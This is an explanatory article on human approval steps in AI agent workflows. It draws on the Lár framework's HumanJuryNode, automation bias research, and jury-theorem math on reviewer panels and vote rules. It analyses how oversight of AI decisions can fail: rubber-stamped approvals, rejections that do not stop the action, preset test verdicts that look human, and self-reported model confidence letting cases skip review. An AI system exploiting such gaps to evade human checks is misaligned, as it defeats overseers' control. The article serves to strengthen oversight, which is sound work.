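# Human jury nodes in agent workflows: panels of human reviewers for high-stakes AI decisions

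## What a human jury node is

A human jury node is a step that pauses an automated workflow until one or more people approve, reject or change what an AI system proposes. Developers put these steps before actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as making a payment, changing live software or refusing credit. The name comes from Lár, an open-source Python framework for building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Banks and hospitals asked a second person to confirm important decisions long before language models existed, and much of the evidence on whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes comes from such places.

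### A loan decision that waits for an answer

Lár's developer, Aadithya Vishnu Sajeev, has published the log of a demonstration run from May 2026. A business client had applied for a credit limit of €500,000. Phi-4, a small language model, rated the risk as critical with a confidence of 0.95 and advised against the loan because of the client's high debt-to-equity ratio and missed payments. Another step determined how much human oversight the case required, and the run then paused at a human jury node set up for a risk officer. The response was "approve", and the program then added a notice about the use of AI and stored the final output.

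The officer's "approve" is ambiguous. The model had advised refusing the credit, so the officer could have accepted the refusal or granted the credit against the model's advice. The rationale in the log, "AI recommendation verified against policy", suggests a refusal, but a reader has to infer this. A bank using such a step for real decisions would do better to offer choices that name the outcome, such as "refuse the loan" and "grant the loan".

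A program of this kind is a workflow graph, a set of steps called nodes, joined by arrows that determine which step runs next. A node may call a language model, run ordinary code, query a database or wait for a person. *Oversee a prior art search AI agent with human-in-the-loop*, an IBM tutorial on the same technique, describes nodes as functions that relay, update and return information. To do this, they need a state, which is a shared store that every node can read and write. In the loan run, the state gained the model's answer, then separate fields for the recommendation, confidence and risk level, and, after the human step, a field called "jury_decision".

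After the decision, a router chooses the next step. Lár's documentation describes a router as an if/else statement in node form that reads a value in the state and applies a fixed rule. *Human in the loop*, a guide from LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph workflow library, shows the simplest case, in which approval sends the run to one node and rejection sends it to another. For a loan, approval might lead to the node that sends the bank's letter, rejection might end the run, and a third choice might return the case to the model for a new draft.

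Human reviewers may take days to answer, so the program usually saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state on disk or in a database, when it halts. It then doesn't have to stay in memory while it waits. In LangGraph, according to LangChain's documentation, the run waits indefinitely until the calling program supplies the human answer and an identifier for the saved run. Similarly, Lár lets an operator kill the process and resume it hours later at the human step. Because the facts may change during a long wait, LangChain advises developers to have the program reread prices, stock or policies before it acts on an old approval. The same applies to a loan applicant's account balance.

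At a human jury node, the surrounding program enforces the halt, whatever the model produces. Writing "ask a person before refusing credit" into the model's instructions would work only if the model followed them. Snath AI, the firm behind Lár, therefore advertises the node as a structural stop. The node ensures that an answer arrives before the next step runs, but it doesn't affect how much thought goes into that answer.

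### One approver, a panel, or a jury of models

Despite the name, the documentation for Lár's *HumanJuryNode* describes a single operator who picks one item from a list of choices. For a panel, meaning two or more human reviewers who decide on the same case, the program also has to collect several votes and apply a rule, such as majority or unanimity, before a router can act on the result.

Lending offers examples of both arrangements, and they are easy to confuse. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), which draws on interviews by a Berlin research institute, describes a traffic-light system in German banks. A green signal means approval and a red one refusal. A yellow signal sends the application to a risk analyst, who examines the file and decides. Front-desk staff have by then already advised the customer and helped to prevent mistakes in the form. Several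 people take part, and HIIG concludes that the picture of a single "human in the loop" does not fit. Yet they work in sequence on different tasks, and on a yellow case it may still be one analyst who judges the risk. (Most of these systems also run on fixed if-then rules and not on machine learning.)

German banking supervision, by contrast, has something close to a true panel of two. BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the financial regulator's minimum requirements for risk management, covers the separation of functions and voting in lending. By default, both the front office, which deals with customers, and the back office approve a loan. An article on the legal news site Mondaq about the April 2026 draft reports an exemption for very small institutions, those with total assets of up to €1 billion. They could skip the double approval if senior management took a direct part in granting risk-relevant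 loans and the bank still handled its lending properly.

Many software developers use "jury" for a panel that includes no people. In the Spring AI Community's *Jury Pattern*, a jury is a collection of automated judges that score an agent's work. One judge may test whether the code compiles, another may run the test suite, and a third may be a language model that assesses quality. The program combines their verdicts by majority vote, by weighted average or by a rule that all must pass. AgentJury also combines the opinions of AI reviewers by fixed rules, and ai-jury uses coding agents to review software changes. These voting rules resemble those of a human panel, which explains the shared word, but an AI jury cannot answer to an applicant or a court for a decision. A workflow can also include both kinds of jury, with models scoring a draft before people see it. The people may then rely too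 heavily on the models' verdict, as they may with any AI recommendation, and a log entry such as "jury: pass" does not show that a person reviewed the draft.

### How a reviewer can look and still miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system.

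Both errors can happen at the loan desk. Suppose the client has guaranteed another firm's debts and the model's summary leaves this out. A reviewer who reads only the summary and approves the credit makes an error of omission. Now suppose the summary lists missed payments that belong to a different company with a similar name. If the reviewer signs the refusal even though the file contains evidence of the mix-up, that is an error of commission. An on-screen warning next to a doubtful claim may help prevent the second error, but nothing on a summary page can reveal a guarantee that the summary omits, so the reviewer has to open the original accounts to find it.

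Kahn and colleagues give cases in which such errors caused great harm. In the first fatal US accident with Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on figures from a faulty accounting system, despite substantial evidence against those figures. The Post Office case didn't involve AI, but a prosecution involves several people, so the scandal is a warning against assuming that adding people to a process is enough to provide a check.

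According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must account for their choices. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model may still lead to fewer bad decisions in total because it makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers are less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

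Reviewers may miss an error because of automation bias, or because the case is hard and they would have got it wrong alone. To separate the two, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, points to a measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, the number of cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. This requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the AI's output, and most approval screens don't collect one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the opposite failure, disuse, in which people disregard a sound aid, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

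Rubber-stamping means approving without a check that could have led to a rejection. It differs from automation bias, in which a person may read the file carefully but trust the model too much. A rubber-stamper may distrust the model entirely but have too many cases to check each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who use AI agents stop paying close attention to what they permit after many requests for permission.

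According to a warning on Lár's project page, a rubber-stamped node will fail an audit. That seems optimistic, since an auditor would first have to recognise the rubber stamp. The rationale in the demonstration log looks like a template. It begins "Reviewed FINANCE case", with "FINANCE" in capitals as in the command that started the run. An officer could leave the same record whether or not they reviewed the case carefully.

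### Measuring a reviewer

Two rates describe how well a reviewer checks AI recommendations. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. In a hypothetical example, three reviewers each check the same 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 100 are wrong and 900 correct.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 100) | Correct ones rejected (of 900) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
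|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the file | 62 | 18 | 62% | 2% | 944 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 900 |
| Rejects 8% at random | 8 | 72 | 8% | 8% | 836 |

The reviewer who approves everything is right nine times out of ten, because the model is. Overall accuracy therefore makes this reviewer look good, and more so as the model improves. The number of rejections doesn't distinguish the reviewer who checks the file from the one who rejects at random, since both turn down 80 recommendations. A manager needs the two rates together to tell all three reviewers apart.

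Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. This is often impossible with loans, because nobody learns whether a refused client would have repaid. Breast screening is easier to study because later tests can confirm or exclude a cancer, and airports can put test items with known answers into the queue. Most approval steps in software have no such answer, so the catch rate remains unknown unless the operator makes an effort to measure it.

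### What a panel is for

Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers and policymakers want human oversight to put ethical priorities into practice and ensure compliance with the law, as well as to catch errors. They add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

Another reason is responsibility, since a refused applicant or a court may want a person who can answer for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a condition called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour lead back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A log with a name and job title meets at most half of this condition, because it identifies the person but doesn't show that they understood anything. Extra reviewers may even weaken responsibility if each of three signatories assumes another has read the accounts.

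A panel may also exist to represent different interests. A bank's front office and back office can both read the same figures correctly and still disagree about how much risk the bank should carry. Their disagreement has no correct answer, so the second vote can't be scored as a catch or a false rejection, but it still has value. Finally, a company may add a human step mainly to meet a legal duty, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems.

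A panel can serve some of these purposes and not others. Three officers who sign every refusal within ten seconds would satisfy a rule that requires three signatures and give a court three names, but they would catch no errors. A panel of skilled, anonymous analysts might catch many errors but leave the applicant with nobody to hold to account.

The value of a panel meant to catch errors depends on whether each reviewer checks the work and whether added reviewers catch what the first one missed. A panel can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Three analysts who carefully read the same summary may all miss a guarantee that it omits. A colleague from another department who has the original accounts might find the guarantee, or might see three signatures and never open the accounts.

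## What more reviewers can add, in numbers

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical argument for a panel is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter is right more than half the time (equally often, in the basic version) and that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, larger odd-numbered groups are more likely to choose correctly, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

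If three reviewers are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such reviewers the majority is right in 94.2% of cases, and with nine, 98.0%.

These figures are averages for a panel, and a particular vote may deserve more or less trust. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a majority is right depends only on its margin, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). If both options were equally likely beforehand, a 3–0 vote by our reviewers is right 98.5% of the time. A 2–1 vote is right 80% of the time, which is no better than one reviewer's opinion.

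### Accuracy hides two kinds of error

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that Condorcet's single figure for competence treats missed errors and false rejections as equally likely. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a stricter competence condition for a court, in which each judge must be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. At a human jury node, the corresponding test is whether reviewers are right more often than not when the AI is wrong. The share of those cases they get right is the catch rate, which can be far below one half.

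This example again uses 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Each reviewer now rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, and the reviewers err independently within each group. The table compares one reviewer with three ways of combining three reviewers' votes. Under a single veto, one rejection stops the action, so approval must be unanimous. "Unanimity" in the table means that all three must reject to stop the action.

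| Rule for stopping the action | Wrong ones caught (of 100) | Correct ones blocked (of 900) | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer rejects | 40.0 | 45.0 | 895.0 |
| Single veto (one of three) | 78.4 | 128.4 | 850.0 |
| Majority (two of three) | 35.2 | 6.5 | 928.7 |
| Unanimity (three of three) | 6.4 | 0.1 | 906.3 |

The majority catches fewer errors than one reviewer, because two people have to notice the same mistake. Larger panels catch even fewer. A majority of five catches 32%, and a very large panel would approve almost every wrong recommendation. The majority makes more right decisions in total than one reviewer (92.9% against 89.5%) only because it blocks fewer correct recommendations.

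The single veto nearly doubles the catch rate, but it also blocks about 14% of the correct recommendations. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with blocking a correct recommendation.

Larger panels can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Marshall and colleagues show that for a group to reduce both kinds of error, the share of votes needed to stop the action must lie between a single reviewer's false rejection rate and catch rate. (They call this share a quorum, which more often means the number of votes that must be cast for a decision to count.) In our example, it must lie between 5% and 40%, so a majority rule requires too many votes. If two rejections out of five are enough, the panel catches 66% of the errors and blocks only 2.3% of the correct recommendations, both better than a single reviewer. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*,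 which pooled radiologists' independent judgements, similarly found that larger groups had more true positives and fewer false ones, with little further gain beyond about nine members.

### Errors that nobody can see in the file

So far we have assumed that reviewers err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain why this assumption is much stronger than it sounds. Even if two reviewers vote in secret and never speak, their errors may be correlated, meaning that they tend to fall on the same cases. In one example, a team of doctors must decide whether a woman is pregnant, but her test result is a rare false negative. Even if each doctor reads the result competently and without consulting the others, all of them will probably be wrong.

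The same can happen with a loan file. Suppose half of the AI's 100 errors leave no trace in the documents the reviewers receive, and each reviewer catches 80% of the other half. One reviewer still catches 40 errors, as before. But three reviewers, any of whom can veto the decision, catch only 49.6, compared with 78.4 when the reviewers were independent. Even a hundred reviewers with the same file could catch at most 50.

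The majority of three, however, now catches 44.8 errors instead of 35.2. Each reviewer is right about the visible errors 80% of the time, so by Condorcet's theorem a majority catches more of them than a single reviewer does. Individual reviewers catch none of the hidden errors, so requiring a majority can't reduce the number caught there.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a jury theorem for this kind of world. In their model, every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right on easy problems and of being wrong on hard ones, where the evidence misleads. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy. If 70% are easy and voters are right on 80% of those and 20% of the rest, one voter is right 62% of the time, a majority of three 66% and a majority of five 68%, and no panel exceeds 70%. *Jury Theorems* reaches a similar limit under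 weaker assumptions.

A reviewer with different evidence can raise this ceiling. If one of the three loan reviewers is replaced by a colleague who has the applicant's original accounts and catches 40% of errors, whether hidden or visible, the panel catches 69 errors under the single-veto rule. That is more than any number of reviewers with the same file could catch, even though the colleague's catch rate is no higher than the others'.

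### Where shared mistakes come from

The file is only one common cause of the reviewers' votes. *Jury Theorems* also lists shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that affect everyone. Reviewers who took the same training course may all have learned to check the debt ratio but not who owns the company. If they report to a manager who dislikes delays, they may all lean towards approval. Secret ballots protect reviewers from each other's influence but do not remove these causes.

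At a human jury node, every reviewer also sees the same AI recommendation. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies a standard model of this situation, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise votes on their own judgement. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability, so the votes of people who copy the leader half the time have a correlation of 0.25.

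When reviewers follow the AI and it is wrong, they approve its error. A reviewer who would catch 80% of the errors unaided but follows the AI in half of the cases catches 40%. What a panel adds depends on which cases its members defer on. If each defers on different cases, a panel of three in which any one member can veto catches 78% of the errors. If a persuasive explanation makes them all defer on the same cases, the panel catches just under 50%, as with the incomplete file. Each reviewer's own record is the same in both situations, so an operator has to check whether the reviewers miss the same errors, which airports can do by planting test items.

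Majority rule fails at an even lower level of deference. Karge's guarantee for large panels holds only while the copying probability is below a limit set by the voters' competence. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time on their own, the limit is 37.5%. At that limit, 62.5% of reviewers judge for themselves and 80% of those are right, so about half of a large panel catches the AI's error. Above the limit, most of the panel will approve when the AI is wrong, even though each member would usually have caught the error alone.

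### The effective number of reviewers

A common way to express the loss from correlation is to ask how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. For n reviewers whose votes have an average pairwise correlation of r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of independent reviewers on a panel of n equals n when there is no correlation between reviewers, and one when the correlation is perfect. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent reviewers. Ten with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than five, which is 1/r, where r is the correlation.

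*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to *Survey Sampling*, a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers use it when they interview people in clusters, such as households on one street, because people in a cluster tend to give similar answers. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula. If each vote has variance v, the average of n correlated votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) uses a related model for numerical estimates and also concludes that dependent sources are worth fewer independent ones, often remarkably few.

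Kohli had nine language models from seven developers classify the relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth about two independent votes on the same kind of task. In Kohli's comparison, samples of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than those of language models, though they were still far from independent. Reviewers who all read the same AI recommendation before voting might well be worth fewer independent votes.

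The effective number only approximates the benefit of adding voters, because it is based on how much the average vote varies, while a majority depends on whether more than half the votes agree. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. One way to produce this correlation, which *The Phases of Hierarchy* uses as its example, is for all members to cast the same vote in half of the cases and vote independently in the rest. A majority of three is then right 84.8% of the time, and a very large panel would be right 90% of the time, although its effective number never exceeds two. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, derives a formula for a different pattern, in which the voters' shared accuracy varies across cases according to a smooth distribution. With the same average accuracy and correlation, that formula gives a majority of three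 an accuracy of only 81.6%.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) states that individual competence and pairwise correlation do not determine how well a majority performs. An effective number close to one is a good reason to doubt that a large panel is worth its cost, but it is not enough to predict what share of errors the panel will catch. This is especially true under a single veto, where that share depends on how often all the reviewers miss the same case.

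### When reviewers vote in turn

Correlation can also arise because reviewers see each other's votes. People may copy those who decided before them even when no one is lazy or timid, and Dietrich and Spiekermann name these information cascades as one of the harmful forms of dependence.

Suppose nine reviewers vote in turn to approve or reject, and the two answers are equally likely to be right. Each reviewer's own judgement is right 80% of the time, and each can see the earlier votes. If the second reviewer privately disagrees with the first, we assume they vote for their own opinion. But if the first two both approve, a third reviewer who privately favours rejection is outnumbered two to one, and can reasonably conclude that approval is more likely to be right. The third reviewer therefore approves whatever their own opinion, so the fourth learns nothing from that vote and faces the same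 choice. From then on everyone approves. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

The first two reviewers are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so about one cascade in 17 goes the wrong way. Nine reviewers voting in turn are right 94.0% of the time, compared with 98.0% when they vote blind, before seeing anyone else's vote. Adding more reviewers who vote in turn would improve accuracy by almost nothing. The vote record also becomes misleading, because it may list nine approvals when only two people's judgements had any effect.

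A single veto is even more fragile, since it relies on a lone dissenter speaking up. In the earlier example, three reviewers who each independently catch 40% of the AI's errors together catch 78%. If the second and third hold back half of their rejections after seeing an approval, the panel's catch rate falls to 62%. If they hold back all of them, it falls to 40%, the same as the first reviewer alone. Software can prevent this by hiding the votes until everyone has decided, though the reviewers will still see the same file and the same AI recommendation.

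The effect of discussion is harder to judge. According to *Jury Theorems*, discussion makes people's opinions more alike but also spreads information, and it probably improves individual judgement in most cases. A reviewer who has found the missing guarantee in the accounts should be able to tell the others. A panel could get some of the benefits of both independent voting and discussion if members first voted blind, then discussed the case and revised their votes, with both rounds recorded.

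All these calculations also assume that people work as hard in a group as they do alone. According to *Jury Theorems*, members of a large group may feel less responsible and make less effort, although company can also motivate them. In the independent example, each reviewer's catch rate would have to fall from 40% to below 16% before three reviewers, any of whom can veto, caught fewer errors than one careful reviewer. There is much less room for slacking with the incomplete file, because three careful reviewers gain less than ten percentage points over one. Experiments with flight crews and other groups have tested how people actually behave.

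### Weak reviewers and weighted votes

Real panels are small, and some members may be right less than half the time, so the near-certainty promised for large groups is of little use to them. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) examines such panels, using academic peer review as its model. If the members' competences are known and their votes are independent, the best rule is a weighted majority in which a member who is right with probability p has the weight log(p/(1 − p)). A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

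In one worked example, five experts have competences of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, so the panel is less accurate than its best member. The ideal weights raise accuracy to 90%, but they give the best expert more weight than the other four combined, so that expert decides every case. A bank in this position could get the same accuracy by employing only its best analyst.

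Reviewers' competences are hard to know, so Abramowitz and colleagues consider a chair who estimates them and sets the weights. A chair who is right only 60% of the time would bring the example panel to 89.8%, because even rough estimates put the experts in the correct order. But the chair no longer votes, so not every panel should have one. When the researchers drew competences evenly from a range that included people below 50%, turning one of five or eleven members into a chair usually lowered accuracy, partly because the chair might be incompetent too. With other distributions, a single chair often helped, but having more than one rarely did.

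Weighting votes also does little to correct shared mistakes. In Kohli's experiment with AI judges, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

A single competence figure would be a misleading way to weight the votes of people reviewing AI recommendations. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors is wrong more often than right on those cases, but reversing their votes would be absurd. Their rejections are strong evidence of an error, because they reject wrong recommendations eight times as often as correct ones. Their approvals are much weaker evidence that a recommendation is correct, because they also approve 60% of the wrong ones. A good vote rule should therefore weight rejections and approvals differently.

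### Choosing a rule from the costs

Whether one rejection should stop an action depends on how likely the recommendation is to be wrong and how much worse it is to miss an error than to block a good decision. The next table sorts the 1,000 recommendations from the independent example by how many of the three reviewers reject them. The last column shows how bad a missed error must be, relative to a blocked good decision, for stopping the action to be the better choice.

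| Rejections (of 3) | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Stop if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 771.6 | 36 times a blocked good decision |
| 1 | 43.2 | 121.8 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 28.8 | 6.4 | 0.22 times |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 times |

For example, stopping every case with exactly one rejection prevents 43.2 errors and blocks 121.8 good decisions, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 121.8/43.2 = 2.8 times as much harm as a blocked good decision. Majority rule is therefore best when a missed error does between 0.22 and 2.8 times as much harm, and a single veto is best between 2.8 and 36 times. Above 36 times, even three approvals do not justify the action, and the organisation should not act on this AI's recommendations with this panel.

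Suppose a bad loan costs a bank €50,000 and a good loan that it turns down costs €5,000 in lost profit. The ratio is ten, so the bank should use a single veto. The cost of a block also depends on what happens next. If a rejection sends the file to a senior analyst for another look, and doesn't refuse the customer outright, a mistaken veto may cost only an hour of work. The ratio is then far higher, and the case for a single veto is stronger. (The calculation leaves out the reviewers' own time, which matters when errors are cheap.)

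Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this approach on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truth of answers. They estimated error rates on half of the items and measured losses on the other half. Choosing the threshold according to the losses that errors cause, as if the votes were independent, reduced the average loss from 60.3 under majority rule to 52.5. Taking correlation into account reduced it further to 50.8. About four fifths of the reduction came from considering the losses that errors cause, although the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. The proportions may differ for people, since the study used AI judges and test questions with known answers.

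Correlation can matter much more when many errors are invisible to every reviewer. In the example of the incomplete file, half of the AI's errors are hidden and each reviewer catches 80% of the rest. If the reviewers still reject 5% of correct recommendations independently, moving from a majority to a single veto catches only 4.8 more errors, while it still blocks 121.8 more good decisions. The veto is better than a majority only if an error does at least 25 times as much harm as a blocked decision. But at that ratio, refusing every recommendation would do even less harm, and it becomes the better choice at a ratio of about 16. The bank, with its ratio of ten, should now use a majority.

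In this example, a recommendation with one rejection is also less likely to be wrong than one with none (3.8% against 6.1%). Visible errors usually get two or three rejections and hidden errors get none, so a single rejection is usually a false alarm. Li and Hai likewise describe how unanimous approval becomes weaker evidence of quality when reviewers' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Each reviewer has the same catch rate and false rejection rate as in the independent example, so a bank that knew only those rates could not tell which vote rule to use.

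## The Lár framework's HumanJuryNode

Lár's HumanJuryNode takes one answer from one person, so it needs no vote rule. Its documentation is still useful because it covers the whole approval step, from what the reviewer sees to what the program stores afterwards. Lár's code repository dates from November 2025 and had ten GitHub stars by February 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. Its developer says the framework implements the advice that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives to companies that build AI agents.

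### From the question to the answer

A developer adding the node to a workflow graph must supply a question (`prompt`) and a list of allowed answers (`choices`). In Lár's example, the question is whether to deploy an AI-written software patch to production, and the answers are "approve", "reject" and "re-generate". The setting `context_keys` lists which values in the program's state the reviewer should see, in this case the changed code and the test results. The program stores the answer under the name given in `output_key` and then runs the step given in `next_node`.

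When a run reaches the node, the executor, which runs the graph in Lár, stops its loop. It prints the listed values from the state in the terminal, along with the question, and waits for an answer that exactly matches one of the listed answers. The program then writes that answer into the state and goes straight to the next node.

The exact match makes the answer easy for a router to read, but a reviewer can request more documents only if the developer has included that choice. The choices can be any text, so a bank could add "request the accounts".

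By default, `context_keys` is an empty list. If a developer forgets to fill it in, the approval step still works, but the reviewer sees only the question. Even with a full list, the node can display only what is already in the program's state, so the reviewer won't see the document that mentions the applicant's guarantee unless an earlier step loaded it.

Developers can also run the workflow without a human reviewer. For automated tests, Lár's documentation suggests putting a verdict into the state before the run starts, or replacing the node with one that writes a fixed value. An "approve" in the state therefore doesn't prove that a person gave it.

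### What a rejection stops

The documented node continues to the same `next_node` whichever listed answer the reviewer gives, although Snath AI advertises that the graph cannot continue "until a human approves". If a developer connects the node directly to a payment step and the reviewer types "reject", the program will store the answer and still make the payment. For the rejection to have any effect, the developer has to add a router or another step that reads the answer. Lár's documentation mentions that a router often follows the node, but the node doesn't require one.

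Lár includes a tool that inspects a graph before it runs. According to Lár's *Deep Dive*, the tool flags any router that has no route to a human step, which checks that cases can reach a reviewer. The documented flags don't cover paths that lead from a rejection to the rejected action.

A later safeguard, Lár's LethalTrifectaGuard, might catch the mistake. It blocks an action if the program is processing untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and is about to act on its own in a way that affects people, unless a human has decided on the case. The rule comes from guidance that Spain's data protection authority published in February 2026. But it is unclear which human decisions satisfy the guard. Lár's *Enterprise Reference Implementation* describes an error if no human step has recorded a decision, and Lár's page on the Nannini paper says the guard proceeds once `jury_decision` "is set".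 On either description, "reject" would satisfy the guard as well as "approve". However, a comment in the sample code reads "safe if jury has approved". The guard also reads the decision from the state, where a preset test verdict looks the same as a human one.

In the documented sequence for the loan demonstration, the human step leads to the guard and then to the node that adds an AI notice to the final output, with no router in between. According to the same page, the graph resumes only on explicit approval. A developer who adopts this design should run it once with "reject" and check the final output.

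### How a case reaches the reviewer

Two other parts of Lár determine which cases a person sees. In the PolicyRegistry, the developer lists each type of action with its risk tier, whether it is reversible, whom it affects and how much oversight it needs. In Lár's example, credit analysis is listed as high-risk, irreversible, affecting third parties and requiring a human decision before the program acts. During the run, the RiskScorerNode combines the action's entry with live data such as the model's confidence, and sends the case to the human jury node if the result crosses a threshold.

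In the loan demonstration, the registry entry alone is enough to send the case to a reviewer, because every action with that level of oversight goes to one. The design is weaker for actions that the developer has rated as less risky, where the live data matter more, because the confidence figure comes from the model itself. The prompt asks for a number between 0 and 1 along with the recommendation. A model that attributes another company's missed payments to the applicant may well report high confidence, and if high confidence lets a case skip review, nobody will check that error. It would be safer to use the figure only to send extra cases to a person when confidence is low, and never to exempt a case from review.

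A separate filter searches the recommendation for words such as "race", "gender" or "disability" and sends any matches to the same human step. It would miss a recommendation that disadvantages a group without naming it. Lár's sample settings for insurance add "postcode" to the list, which helps only if the model mentions the postcode in its recommendation.

### Parallel analyses and two human steps

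Some workflows run several analyses of one case in parallel and then merge them. In Lár, a ReduceNode writes the merged summary and deletes the separate results, so a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell what any one analysis found. Lár's *BranchTriageNode API Reference* gives the example of a drug trial. The safety analysis reports severe liver damage and three deaths, and rates the risk critical. The analyses of effectiveness and regulatory compliance both rate it medium, and the merged rating could be medium as well.

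The BranchTriageNode runs before the merge. It copies each analysis's risk level and one-sentence finding into a list that remains after the merge, and sets a flag if any risk level reaches a chosen threshold, by default "critical". A router sends flagged cases to an early human step. All cases then go through the merge to a final human step, where the reviewer sees the overall rating and the list.

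This improves on a bare summary, although the reviewer still reads three model-written sentences, not the trial data. The node also handles failures badly. If an analysis returns nothing readable, the node ranks it below "low", so it can never trigger the early step. The gap appears in the list, but a missing safety analysis should be treated as at least as urgent as an alarming one.

In the sample code, the program continues to the merge whatever the reviewer answers at the early human step, and the final step doesn't display that answer. If someone rejects the drug at the first step because of the deaths, the program records the rejection in its state but doesn't act on it. Hiding the first answer makes sense because a second judgement is more useful when the reviewer hasn't seen the first, but the program then has to act on both. If two independent reviewers each catch 40% of wrong recommendations,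 as in the earlier example, together they would catch 64% if either could stop the action, but only 40% if just the final answer counts.

Version 2.1.0, which PyPI's *recent updates for lar-engine* dates to 10 May 2026, added the triage node. Lár's description of that version lists no feature for collecting votes from several people at one node. A developer can place two human jury nodes in a row, but both store their answer as `jury_decision` by default, so the second would overwrite the first. The developer has to give the answers separate names and write the vote rule as ordinary code.

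### The AuthorityRecord

The basic node stores only the chosen word. To keep a fuller vote record, the developer connects the node to an AuthorityLedger, a file that collects an AuthorityRecord for each decision. The table lists the fields Lár describes, where each value comes from, and what the published record of the loan decision contains.

| Field | Source of the value | Published loan record |
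|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's identity | Setting chosen by the developer | reviewer@enterprise.org |
| Reviewer's role | Setting chosen by the developer | Risk Officer |
| Proposed action | Text written by the developer | Absent |
| Risk score | RiskScorerNode | Absent |
| Decision | Reviewer's answer | approve |
| Rationale | Reviewer's answer to a second prompt | One general sentence on the case and one on policy |
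| Time | Computer's clock | 2 May 2026, 22:18 UTC |
| Values shown to the reviewer | Program's state | Absent |

The reviewer supplies only the decision and the rationale. The reviewer's identity comes from a setting, and the address in the loan record is Lár's default when nobody has entered another, so it doesn't show who was at the terminal. If two risk officers share a terminal, or one covers for the other during a holiday, the ledger will attribute both people's decisions to whoever is named in the settings.

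The description of the proposed action can be equally uninformative. Lár's documentation calls it the exact action under review, but the sample code would give the same description for every loan: "Credit analysis — external action pending". The most useful part of the record is therefore the copy of the values shown to the reviewer, which an auditor can use to judge whether the evidence supported the decision.

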